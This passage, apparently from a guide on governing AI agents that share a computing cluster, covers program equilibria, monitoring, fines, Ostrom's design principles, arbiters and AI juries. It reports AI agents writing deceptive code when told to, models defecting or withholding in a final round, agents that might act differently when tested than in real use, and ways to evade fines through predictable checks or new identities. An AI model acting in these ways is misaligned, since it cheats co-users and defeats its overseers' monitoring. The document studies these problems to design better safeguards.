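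The identity test is fragile. Andrew Critch, in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), gives the example of a program that defects against a copy of itself with an added comment, even though the two behave identically. If A's owner corrected a spelling mistake, that could start a scramble. Owners can still use the test if they agree on every character beforehand, and again at every update.

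Barasz, Christiano and colleagues proposed a fix based on proofs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. This looks circular when two FairBots meet, because each needs a proof about the other. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves this circularity. Let *P* be the statement that both programs cooperate.

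1. If a proof of *P* exists, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and therefore cooperates. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true.
2. The programs' own proof system can carry out the reasoning in step 1, so it proves the sentence "if *P* is provable, then *P*".
3. Löb's theorem states that a system that proves this sentence also proves *P* itself. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that", □(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*.
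4. So a proof of *P* exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

The two programs can now differ in wording, and FairBot won't cooperate with a program that always defects, because no sound proof system proves that such a program cooperates. But the proofs can be hard to find. Critch extended the approach to programs with limited computing power. However, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points to Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can decide for every program whether it will behave in a given way. FairBot will therefore sometimes defect against a program that would have cooperated, because it found no proof.

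Caspar Oesterheld proposed a fix in 2019 that replaces proofs with simulation. With a small probability *ε*, the program cooperates without checking what the other program would do. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. At every level, the chain has a chance *ε* of ending in cooperation, which each earlier level then copies, so both programs cooperate. With *ε* at 5%, the chain is 20 levels long on average.

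On the cluster, this program would cooperate on 5% of days with an agent that always took what it could. That agent would get an average of 0.05 × 75 + 0.95 × 20 = 22.75 hours, far fewer than 60. Some opponents might never finish running, so the rules need a default for that case. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) suggests treating failure to finish as defection.

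#### Tests with language models

Language models can do the same thing more loosely, by reading the other program and judging what it will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was correct about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with meaningless characters. Programs that used randomness were harder to judge.

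An accuracy of 88% is lower than it sounds for this purpose. If A and B each independently misjudged an honest program 12% of the time, at least one would do so in 23% of meetings and might start a scramble. The question was also easy, and a program that cooperates with an unconditional cooperator might still exploit an opponent with some other weakness.

In a second experiment, pairs of agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for ten successive matches and saw the opponent's previous program before writing each new one. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the last group often wrote code mainly to mislead, but they didn't earn much more than their opponents. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match. In later matches they did so much less and relied mainly on the history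 of play.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated how successful types of agent spread through a population. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of honest agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over. So readable code alone didn't guarantee that honest agents would prevail.

Lin and colleagues also had a language model write programs in response to an opponent's code. Their agents found the best outcome in three small coordination games, but less reliably in a game about gathering food. These tasks rewarded both agents for working together, so neither had a reason to cheat. The results therefore don't show whether reading code can bind an agent that has such a reason.

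### Can anyone verify a neural network's conduct?

All of this assumes that an agent's program determines what the agent does. For an agent built on a language model, the readable code mostly sends text to the model and carries out the reply. The decisions depend on the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its instructions. An honest owner and a ruthless one may rent the same model and run the same code but give their agents different instructions, which B never sees.

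Having the weights would not help B much. Lin and colleagues describe the obstacles to one network reading another. A network may have billions of weights, and a second network that takes them all as input would have to be larger still, so the first would have to grow in turn to read the second. Very different weights can also produce the same behaviour, since rearranging a network's internal units changes the list of weights without changing what the network does. Nobody currently has a general method for proving from the weights that a large language model will keep an agreement.

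B's owner can fall back on weaker evidence. A digital fingerprint of the weights and instructions can confirm that A is still running the version B's owner approved, though not that this version is trustworthy. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* explores another possible basis for cooperation, in which an agent might cooperate with opponents that are similar enough to it. But in CoopEval, the newer models defected without a mechanism even when they played against copies of themselves, although nobody had told them who their opponent was.

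If A completes 300 days of testing without a breach, B's owner can be 95% confident that A's breach rate is below about 1%. This assumes that A behaves the same way in real use, but an agent that can tell a test from real use may behave differently.

The owners can avoid most of the problem by not asking the language model to make the binding decision. As in the experiments on written strategies, A's language model could write or choose a short scheduling program once, and B could check it by reading, proof or simulation. The cluster would have to run exactly the program B checked and accept A's jobs only from it, because a proof about the program doesn't restrain A if the language model can still submit jobs directly.

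## Detecting breaches and punishing them

A discount factor of 0.27 keeps A to its 60 hours if B learns of a breach on the day it happens and knows who committed it. On a real cluster, B may find out late, miss the breach or suspect the wrong user, and each of these makes cheating more profitable.

### What the agents must be able to see

Suppose B gets 5 useful hours on Tuesday instead of 40. A may have taken too much, a cooling fault may have shut down half the machines, or an account that B has never seen may have submitted jobs. B needs three kinds of record to tell these causes apart.

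Detecting breaches requires tracking three things. The first is each agent's use, since a figure for the whole cluster can't show who used what. The second is identity. If A's main account uses exactly its quota of 60 hours while its owner runs another 15 hours of jobs under a different name, a log of accounts shows no breach by A. The third is how much of the resource is available. If a fault cuts the day's supply to 60 hours, A can use all of them without exceeding its quota, leaving none for B. The owners could prevent this by writing the shares as percentages, which would give A 36 of the 60 hours and B 24.

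The scheduler should keep these records itself. Agents that report their own use can misreport it, as some teams in DARPA's contest did with the positions of their radios.

### Late and uncertain detection

If B notices A's overuse only after five days, A gets 75 hours on each of those days and 20 on every later one. It does at least as well by keeping the agreement if

60 ≥ 75 − 55*δ*⁵.

So *δ*⁵ must be at least 15/55, and *δ* at least 0.77. If the only record is a monthly bill, A needs a discount factor of at least 0.96. With the factor of 0.86 from the earlier example, A would keep to its share if breaches were detected within eight days, but not if detection took nine.

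B would probably notice sooner on this cluster, because B loses 35 hours a day. If 35 other users each lost one hour a day instead, weeks might pass before anyone looked into it.

Fines have to make up for the breaches that nobody notices. A one-day breach is worth 15 hours to A, or 15 credits. If the monitor catches one breach in five, a fine of *F* credits costs A an average of *F*/5 per breach, so the fine must be at least 75 credits. The fine of 20 credits in the earlier contract would cost A only 4 on average. To compensate B fully for its average loss of 35 hours, the fine would have to be 175 credits.

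False alarms raise the minimum fine. Suppose the monitor fines A on 2% of the days when A has done nothing wrong. Cheating then increases A's risk of a fine by 18 percentage points instead of 20, so the fine must be at least 15/0.18, or about 83 credits. An honest A would lose an average of 1.7 credits a day to mistaken fines.

These figures apply only if A can't predict the checks. A monitor that inspects every fifth day also checks a fifth of all days, but A can safely cheat on the other four. A must also have the credits to pay, so the owners could collect a deposit in advance.

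### Ostrom's principles and the laboratory

Three of the design principles in Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* concern detection and punishment:

- **Boundaries.** Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- **Monitoring.** The people who check the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
- **Graduated sanctions.** A first or minor offence brings a small penalty, and serious or repeated offences bring larger ones.

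A small first penalty allows for mistakes and emergencies. It also reassures other users that somebody is watching, which matters because many people follow a rule only while they believe others do.

Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, adds that users in the field tend to choose rules that are easy to check. On the cluster, the owners could give A all the machines from midnight until 14:24 and B the rest of the day, a 60–40 split. A single log entry would then prove a breach, whereas checking a limit on average use would require adding up a whole day's use.

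Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992) tested whether agreements need penalties. Participants divided tokens between a shared pool, whose return fell as the group invested more, and a safe alternative. In some sessions they could talk, in others they could pay a fee to fine one another, and in others they talked once and could then impose fines. Standard game theory predicts that neither talking nor fining will help, because talk binds nobody and each person would rather someone else paid to impose the fines.

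The table gives Ostrom's later summary of the results for participants with 25 tokens a round, including a further series in which groups could write their own agreement. The scores are percentages of the most a group could gain from the pool. A negative score means the pool returned less than the safe alternative would have.

| Rules | Score | Score after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | −3% | – |
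| Talk before every round | 62% | – |
| Fines without talk | 39% | No gain left |
| One talk, then fines | 85% | 69% |
| Group chose its own plan and fines | 93% | – |
| Group declined to do so | 56% | – |

Fines alone raised the pool's yield, but the participants spent the entire gain on punishing one another. They paid 5 to 20 cents to impose each fine of 10 to 80 cents. Most fines went to people who had overused the pool, but a few went to people who had used little, apparently because someone who had been fined suspected them of imposing the fine.

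The last two rows are weaker evidence than the others because only six groups took part, and the four that managed to write an agreement may have been more cooperative from the start. Those four broke their agreements in 4% of decisions, while the two groups without one had a defection rate of 42%.

Later experiments support the finding that penalties work poorly without an agreement. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, Cason and Gangadharan (2016) found that fines alone raised neither cooperation nor the yield in a similar setting. This is a reason to settle the cluster's 60/40 split before attaching penalties to it. Agents that can fine each other but haven't agreed on what counts as overuse may just waste credits.

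### Copies and new names

Monitoring is easier with software than with people. A scheduler can record every job with little overhead, while a fisher who wants to catch a cheat has to be out on the water. Boundaries and graduated sanctions are harder to apply to AI agents, because both depend on users who stay the same. Ostrom notes that users in the field tend to admit people who live nearby permanently and have a long-term stake in the resource, and an agent has neither tie.

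If every agent on the cluster were entitled to a share, A's owner could start a second copy and claim two. If the members expelled A for cheating, the owner could bring back an identical program under another name. The members should therefore assign quotas, records and fines to the owner. This makes evasion harder but not impossible, since an owner can register a new company.

A lenient first penalty can make evasion worthwhile. If the monitor catches one breach in five and the first one caught brings only a warning, A can expect to commit five breaches, worth 75 credits in total, by the time it is warned. If a new identity costs less than 75 credits, A's owner can profit by discarding the old one after each warning and starting again.

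The owners could require a deposit of at least 75 credits from each newcomer and keep it if the newcomer leaves after a warning. They could also put newcomers on probation. If A got 50 hours a day instead of 60 for its first eight days, it would lose 80 hours each time it took a new identity. A deposit is fairer to honest newcomers, who eventually get it back, but it shuts out those who can't raise the money.

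When A's owner replaces the model, the old record still shows how the owner behaves but is weak evidence of how the new model will behave. The monitor could check more often for a while after the change. If it caught half of all breaches instead of a fifth, a fine of 30 credits would be enough.

Verbal rebukes, the easiest penalty for people to impose, may also have no effect on software. In the experiments with repeated talk, participants often used insults to shame an unidentified cheat into complying again. A rebuke can affect a language model only if the text reaches it and remains in its memory, and a restart may erase it. A public record doesn't guarantee better conduct either, as the poor results for reputation in CoopEval showed.

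### Who pays for the monitoring

With two agents, B has a strong reason to watch A, because B suffers the whole loss. In a larger group, each member bears only part of it. Suppose ten neighbours share the 35 hours lost to A's breach, so each loses 3.5, and tracing and stopping the breach would take one of them 5 hours. The group would save 30 hours overall, but whoever did the work would lose 1.5 hours more than by doing nothing, so each would prefer someone else to do it. Economists call this a second-order dilemma, since the users must now cooperate to enforce cooperation.

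The punishment that worked between A and B, taking what one can, also becomes too indiscriminate. If one of the ten neighbours overused the cluster to punish A, it would hurt the other nine as well. A fine or a reduced quota affects only the offender.

The neighbours could each contribute half an hour towards a shared monitor. They would again be tempted to cheat, though for a smaller gain, so the scheduler should deduct the time automatically. Admitting fewer users doesn't necessarily help. Ostrom points out that a smaller group has fewer potential rule-breakers but also fewer people to keep watch or pay for a guard.

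Another possibility is to pay the fine to whoever discovers the breach. Suppose a check costs B 1 credit and discovering a breach earns it 75. B gains by checking only if A cheats on more than one day in 75, and A gains by cheating only if B checks on fewer than one day in five. In equilibrium, B checks on one day in five and A cheats on one day in 75. Breaches become rare but never stop, because B would have no reason to check if they did. Doubling the fine halves both rates. The reward also gives B a motive to accuse A falsely, so A needs a way to contest accusations.

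A monitor funded entirely by fines has a similar weakness, because it has no income if it deters every breach. Paying the monitor a fixed fee and giving the fines to the users who suffered the loss avoids this.

### What language models do when they can punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the choice between a group with penalties and one without. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group and decided how many of its 20 tokens to give to that group's common project. The program multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the group's members. If all seven agents were in one group, a contributor got back 0.23 of each token it gave.

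Members of the group with sanctions then had another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on one another. Each token spent could reward another agent by 1 or punish it by 3. Each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone gave everything and 40 if nobody gave anything. The agents couldn't talk, and the program changed their names every round, so nobody could identify a repeat offender.

The table compares the models with people in an earlier experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues. The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A free-riding decision is a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer.

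| | Average contribution | Joined the group with sanctions | Free-riding decisions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | – | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
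| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100.0% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |

The paper's title fits the two o1 models best. All the reasoning models contributed less than the others, but o3-mini at medium effort never free-rode and always chose the group with sanctions. o3-mini's average contribution also rose with more reasoning. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run, so chance may explain part of the pattern. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the rules and wording for Llama and o1-mini, the contrast between those two largely held. The newer models in CoopEval also defected more than GPT-4o when nothing bound them to cooperate, but reasoning was not the only difference between them and GPT-4o.

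Unlike people, every model rewarded more often than it punished. A reward transfers one token between agents and leaves the total unchanged, while a punishment destroys four tokens. These losses can exceed the gains from contributing. In the run of o3-mini at high effort, agents contributed more than twice as much as o1-mini's but earned only 37 tokens a round, less than if they had all contributed nothing and neither rewarded nor punished one another.

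It is harder to tell whether the generous models would have punished free-riders. Every group consisted of copies of one model, so the Llama agents had almost no free-riders to punish. An owner who wants to know whether its agent will enforce a rule needs to test it alongside an agent that breaks the rule.

#### Groups that write a norm

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, tested punishment on a shared stock of fish without telling the agents how their actions led to payoffs. In each round, an agent decided how hard to fish and could pay to punish another. It saw how a few others had done, proposed a rule for the group and voted on the proposals. An agent's wealth changed each round by

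harvest − consumption − *γ* (if it punished someone) − *β* (if someone punished it).

The researchers first tried simple programs instead of language models. Each program picked another at random, inspected it with probability *m* and punished any violation with probability *p*. A violator could therefore expect *m* × *p* punishments a round, however large the group. If both probabilities were 0.5, a violator would be punished once every four rounds on average, so the penalty would have to be at least four times the gain from a violation to offset it. When the researchers switched punishment off after 15 rounds, the stock collapsed sooner.

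They then ran seven language models, which judged violations for themselves, for up to 50 rounds. In further runs with three of them, the researchers removed the vote, the information about others' success, or both, but kept the power to punish. The language-model results therefore concern shared rules and learning from others, and only the runs with simple programs show the effect of punishment.

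Groups that had neither a vote nor information about others' success lasted 16.2 rounds on average, compared with 21.0 for all groups in these runs. Groups with only the information did little better, averaging 17.6 rounds, and it may have led agents to copy whoever was overfishing most profitably. Voting alone sometimes worked better than voting and information together. Groups of agents with selfish starting instructions lasted 38.2 rounds when they could only vote.

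These results also complicate the claim about reasoning. When the stock grew quickly, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lasted significantly longer than the six other models. When the stock grew slowly, Llama-3.3-70B, the most generous model in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, was among the smaller models whose runs collapsed early. But Gupta and colleagues ended a run as soon as any agent starved, so an agent could also fail by fishing too little. An owner can't assume that a model's ranking in one game will hold in another.

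#### A cheat in the last round

A more recent experiment had no penalties, but it reveals two problems in designing them. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five models play 3,950 games. In each game, six agents started with 40 units each and gave 0, 2 or 4 to a shared fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund fell short of 120 units, there was a stated probability that all six would lose their remaining units. An equal share of the target was 2 units per agent per round, or 20 in total.

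Qwen3-235B usually gave its 2 units for nine rounds and then nothing in the tenth. When the fund needed one more round of equal shares, it withheld its contribution in 92% of cases, compared with 0.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when Qwen replaced one of them, the group succeeded in 11 of 30 games.

A monitor that looked only at average compliance would have given Qwen a good record after nine rounds. A fine taken from future earnings also can't punish a breach in the last round, because no earnings follow it. On the cluster, the owners could hold each agent's deposit until after its final day and give more weight to breaches that do the most damage.

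The other problem is that the models barely responded to the level of risk. Four of the five gave about 20 units at every risk level from 10% to 100%, even though giving nothing was best for the group when the risk was below 50%. Four also gave when there was no risk, so the risk of losing everything can't fully explain their giving. When asked separately, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy paid more, but they kept giving the same amounts.

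The models responded to their partners. Grok 4.20 gave far more than its share, and GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 10.5 units instead of 20 when it played with five Grok agents. Huynh and colleagues note that whoever gives least in a group earns most, whatever happens to the fund. Without penalties, a generous agent can therefore end up covering the others' shares.

The fine of 75 credits assumes that A weighs its gain from cheating against the expected penalty. If A runs on a model that ignores the expected penalty, a higher fine may not change its behaviour. The owners can test this by running the agents with fines of 20, 75 and 150 credits, and with the monitor catching from a tenth to a half of breaches. If A overuses the cluster just as often in every case, they should have the scheduler refuse its excess jobs instead of charging for them afterwards.

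## Settling disputes without a person

A monitor that wrongly fines A on 2% of days will do so about seven times a year, so A needs a way to contest fines. B also needs a way to complain about overuse that the monitor missed. The right procedure depends on what the agents disagree about.

| What they contest | Example on the cluster | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Both agents request the last eight GPUs at 14:00 | An arbiter, meaning fixed code that admits or rejects actions by stated rules |
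| Facts | A denies submitting the jobs logged under its name | Records that neither agent can alter |
| Meaning | The agreement limits "use", and A argues that crashed jobs don't count | An adjudicator |
| Remedy | A admits the overuse but objects to a fine of 75 credits | A published scale of penalties, or an adjudicator where the scale leaves room |

A dispute over which job has priority must be settled before either can start, and the GPUs sit idle until then. Other disputes usually arise after the event, so a hearing can take minutes or days while both agents keep using their shares.

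### One dispute from complaint to appeal

Suppose Tuesday's log shows 68 GPU-hours for A and 32 for B instead of the agreed 60 and 40. B's agent files a complaint that names the clause and the day and asks for the standard fine of 75 credits. It also posts a bond of 10 credits, which it loses if the complaint fails.

The dispute service freezes Tuesday's records and gives both agents the same copy. A replies that the scheduler crashed one of its jobs at 09:00 and that running the job again took eight hours. The records confirm this, so the agents now disagree only about what "use" means and what the remedy should be.

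The adjudicator finds that the agreement defines use as "GPU-hours allocated", so the repeated job counts and A exceeded its share. But the owners set the fine of 75 credits to deter deliberate breaches that usually go unnoticed, and A gained nothing from the crash. The adjudicator therefore orders A only to make up B's loss. B can't use more than 40 hours a day, so eight extra hours on Wednesday would be useless to it, and A has to pay eight credits instead. The service takes them from A's deposit and holds them for a day in case A appeals.

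An appeal also needs a bond. If A would lose *d* credits by failing and recover *v* by succeeding, it gains by appealing only if its chance of success is above

*d* / (*d* + *v*).

If the bond is four credits and A stands to recover eight, A should appeal if it has more than a one-in-three chance of winning. With a bond of 75 credits, it would need a 90% chance, which in practice rules out appeals over small sums. The bond should therefore grow with the claim.

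The owners have to agree on most of this beforehand. For high-value commitments, Reid and colleagues recommend naming the arbitrators, the standards of evidence and the cancellation period in the contract, but they warn that this kind of remedy works only at human speed. In *Agent TCP/IP*, Muttoni and Zhao (2025) propose machine-readable licences between agents that include a field for dispute resolution. They also suggest recording every draft of a negotiation, so that neither agent can later misrepresent what they agreed. The drafts would help settle what "use" means. If they showed that the agents had replaced "completed GPU-hours" with "GPU-hours allocated", A could hardly claim that crashed jobs don't count.

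### When two requests clash

*Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) examines requests that are each valid but can't all go ahead. If the software grants them in order of arrival, a different order can change who gets access, even if the requests stay the same. If it refuses all conflicting requests, order no longer matters, but the agents may get nothing useful done.

On the cluster, a first-come rule would favour the agent with a faster model or a shorter network connection. The arbiter could instead collect requests for one second and first serve the agent that has used the smaller fraction of its share. If A has used 36 of its 60 hours by 14:00 and B has used 16 of its 40, the fractions are 60% and 40%, so B goes first.

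A rule about turns is not enough when agents keep changing a shared setting, because each change can prompt another.

#### Two radio agents that undo each other's work

In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) built an arbiter called AURA for this problem. Their test network had one mobile-phone cell, which could hand out 51 resource blocks (small units of radio capacity) in each time slot. Two virtual networks, or slices, shared the cell. Slice 1 needed delays of no more than 18 milliseconds, and slice 2 needed at least 8 megabits per second. Each slice had a quota of blocks, initially 22 for slice 1 and 18 for slice 2. A cap on the total, initially 48 blocks, represented energy saving.

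A latency agent and an energy agent ran with no information about each other. Every five seconds, the latency agent could add two blocks to the quota of a slice that was missing its target. The energy agent lowered the cap by two blocks when the slices were using less than 72% of it and raised it by two when they were using more than 92%.

When the latency agent enlarges slice 1's quota to create spare room, the energy agent treats the room as waste and lowers the cap. If the quotas add up to more than the cap, the cell shrinks both in proportion. With quotas of 30 and 18 and a cap of 40, for example, the slices would get only 25 and 15 blocks. Delays rise, and the latency agent asks for more again. Old measurements make this worse because a change takes about seven seconds to show up in the data, so an agent that acts every five seconds takes another step before it can see the effect of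 the last one.

#### The three checks

With AURA in place, the agents can't change the settings directly. They submit proposals, and the arbiter admits a proposal only if it passes three checks:

- **Feasibility.** After the change, the quotas must fit under the cap, the cap must not exceed 51 blocks, and slice 1 must keep a guaranteed minimum.
- **Waiting time.** Nobody has changed the same setting in the past eight seconds.
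- **Minimum size.** The change is at least one block.

When proposals conflict, those that restore a network slice's promised service take priority over those that raise throughput, and those that save energy come last. An agent whose proposal fails is told which check it failed.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that these rules bring the changes to an end:

1. The waiting time of eight seconds is longer than the delay of seven. An agent therefore never changes a setting before it can see the effect of the previous change to that setting.
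2. Every admitted change brings the most important unmet goal closer without harming a more important goal that the network already meets.
3. The settings move in whole steps between fixed limits, so only finitely many combinations exist. A series of changes that always improves matters can't return to an earlier combination and must stop.
4. It stops at or very near a feasible combination, which need not be the best one.

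Step 2 is the weak point of the argument because the checks don't enforce it. The arbiter tests whether the blocks fit but doesn't test whether a change brings any goal closer. With quotas of 22 and 18, an agent could lower the cap from 48 to 46, raise it again nine seconds later and repeat this forever, passing all three checks each time. The argument therefore holds only for agents that respond sensibly to what they measure, but AURA is meant to work with agents whose reasoning nobody can inspect. The argument also assumes steady demand, since a change in traffic can start a new series of adjustments.

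#### What AURA achieved

The researchers ran each of four arrangements five times, for six minutes each time. The table gives averages, and the movement figures leave out the first 40 seconds.

| | No agents | Latency agent alone | Both, no arbiter | Both, with AURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of the cap (blocks) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| Movement of slice 1's quota (blocks) | 0.0 | 19.0 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
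| Slice 2 too slow | 0.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% | 0.3% |
| Slice 1 over its delay limit | 82.8% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 92.9% |

The cap swung only when both agents were active, and AURA almost stopped the swings. But the swings were less regular than the theory predicts. When traffic rose and fell a second time without the arbiter, the cap moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five runs.

AURA also ended the starvation of slice 2, which had missed its target 40 to 55% of the time when the agents acted freely. But the 55% rate occurred with the latency agent alone, so one agent can starve a neighbouring slice by enlarging its own quota, without any conflict between agents. A simple limit on quotas would prevent that.

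The protected slice did not benefit, and its delays were numerically worst under AURA. Much of the delay is due to the simulator, where it often exceeded 18 milliseconds with no agents running. AURA can also block quota increases that could reduce the delay. A typical end state had quotas of 26 and 18 and a cap of 44. The latency agent couldn't add two blocks because the quotas would then total 46, and the energy agent couldn't lower the cap to 42 because they already totaled 44. Of the 548 proposals that the arbiter rejected, 537 failed the feasibility check. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest letting an agent propose a higher quota and a higher cap in one step.

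Fixed settings without agents did about as well as AURA, or better, on all four measures. The only visible gain from the agents was a cap of about 44 blocks instead of 48. The experiment therefore shows that an arbiter can keep agents from harming a network, but not that the agents improved it. The radio signals were simulated. The researchers gave both agents simple fixed rules so that they could attribute the swings to the interaction between them. They have not yet tested AURA with agents that learn or run on language models.

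The waiting time would still help with the fight over the cluster's job time limit, which A and B changed forty times a day. If each change had to stay in place for twelve hours, they could make at most two a day. The owners would also need to decide whose proposal takes effect when the twelve hours are up. In AURA, each proposal carries its own priority class, so an agent could label everything urgent. The owners should assign the classes themselves or limit how many proposals an agent can mark urgent.

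### Proving what happened

To settle disputes about facts, the agents need records that nobody can change undetected. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory prototype in which every agent has a certified identity and signs a record of each action. The system collects 128 records in a batch and computes a short digital fingerprint of each. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until it has a single fingerprint to store in a ledger that several organisations keep jointly. Changing any record would change this final fingerprint. Proving that a given record was in the batch takes only seven other fingerprints, one for each round of pairing needed to reduce 128 to one.

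In a dispute, the system retrieves the records, checks them against the ledger and compares them with fixed rules, such as a ban on using certain tools. If it finds a violation, code on the ledger can confiscate part of the offender's deposit or revoke its permissions. The median time to enter a full batch of records in the ledger was less than 174 milliseconds. That doesn't include the time to fill the batch, which would be more than two hours if the agents produced one record a minute. Hu and colleagues also measured how well a separate module detected attacks, but those tests don't show how often the dispute procedure reaches the right result.

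A signature proves who submitted a record, not that the record is true. If A signs a statement that it used 60 hours when it used 75, the ledger preserves the false statement. On the cluster, the scheduler should therefore sign the usage records it keeps. If A's owner also runs the scheduler, B needs a second meter.

### Deciding what a rule means

If the agreement doesn't define "use", the agents can't settle from logs whether a crashed job counts as use. They then need a judge, which could be a language model or a group of people with money at stake.

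#### Jurors who stake money

The staked version already works on a large scale. Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, uses a system called UMA to decide which bets have won. As Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) explain in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, somebody states the outcome and posts a bond. The statement stands unless someone objects within a set period, in which case holders of UMA's digital token vote. Those with more tokens at stake have more votes. Of about 140,000 events on Polymarket, 558 (0.4%) led to a dispute, so most questions never need the expensive vote.

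One dispute arose from a bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He came to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and people who had bet more than $200 million disagreed about whether that was a suit. The voters decided it wasn't. Some traders complained that a few large token holders had too much influence, and UMA's co-founder denied any manipulation.

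Voting by stake allows that kind of control when turnout is low. If the holders of only 20% of all tokens vote, someone with just over 10% can decide the result alone. A stake deters dishonest votes only if jurors would lose more than they could gain from a false ruling, including through bribes and their own bets. If a scheme pays jurors for voting with the majority, they profit from guessing how the others will vote, which may differ from what the evidence supports. Such a vote would also cost more than the eight credits claimed in a dispute on the cluster.

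#### AI adjudicators

Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could replace the voters. Five models with web search judged each of 259 disputed markets three times, and the researchers took each model's majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA's decision in 89.6% of cases, Qwen Max in 89.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.0%, GPT-4o in 78.4% and GPT-4o's search version in 71.4%.

These percentages measure agreement with the voters, who may have been wrong. Chance is also too weak a baseline for comparison. If the voters had answered "no" in 80% of the disputes, a program that always answered "no" would agree with them 80% of the time. The researchers told the models to search only for information from before the vote, but that instruction can't guarantee that later information didn't influence the answers.

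The study also shows that an adjudicator can be consistent without being accurate. The search version of GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times in 86% of cases, more often than ordinary GPT-4o, but it agreed with the voters less often. An owner who tests adjudicators only by repeating questions could therefore choose the less accurate one.

Better-written rules won't remove the need for a judge. When Wen and colleagues showed models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had led to disputes, the best model identified the disputed ones with only 57% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They conclude that most disputes arise because the events and evidence are confusing, not because the wording is unclear.

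#### Internet Court

A service for disputes between AI agents now exists, though so far on a small scale. On 10 July 2026, 27 companies launched an open standard called Internet Court, as The Sociable reported in *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026). Earlier instructions for agents, listed by Heurist (2026), describe a version that ran on a test network. In that version, the contract states a claim, guidelines for judging it and the evidence that each side may submit. If both agents agree on the outcome, the contract settles at once. Otherwise, an AI jury rules for one side or finds the matter undetermined.

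The jury consists of computers that run different language models and decide by majority vote, according to GenLayer, the project behind it. ENTER.CO's *Crean la "Internet Court" para resolver disputas entre agentes de IA* says the standard also allows UMA and a similar service, Kleros, to adjudicate. In its example, which is close to the cluster, an agent buys computing from an AI service and automatically receives the agreed compensation when the log shows an outage.

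The founders have small claims in mind. They told Forbes that hiring a lawyer isn't worthwhile in a dispute over $10,000, while their system might settle it for a few cents (*AI agenti dobivaju vlastiti internetski sud*). The system's uses are limited so far. For example, Collective Memory, a platform that pays users for photographs and videos, uses it when somebody contests a picture.

Owners who use such a court should decide in advance what happens if the jury finds a matter undetermined. On the cluster, the credits could stay where they are. B would then lose out when the evidence is unclear, and A would be at less risk from weak accusations.

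### How much a panel adds

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%.

Three copies of one model that always make the same mistakes are right only 80% of the time, because the extra votes repeat the first. Real panels fall somewhere in between. Suppose that the three judges share a single judgment in 56% of cases and judge independently in the rest. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then 0.56, and the majority is right in

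0.56 × 80% + 0.44 × 89.6% = 84.2%

of cases. More than half of the benefit of having three judges is gone.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of exactly that size between three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models had to say which of two answers was better in 400 cases with a known solution. To express what a correlation costs, the researchers converted it into an equivalent number of independent judges. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, this is

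*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

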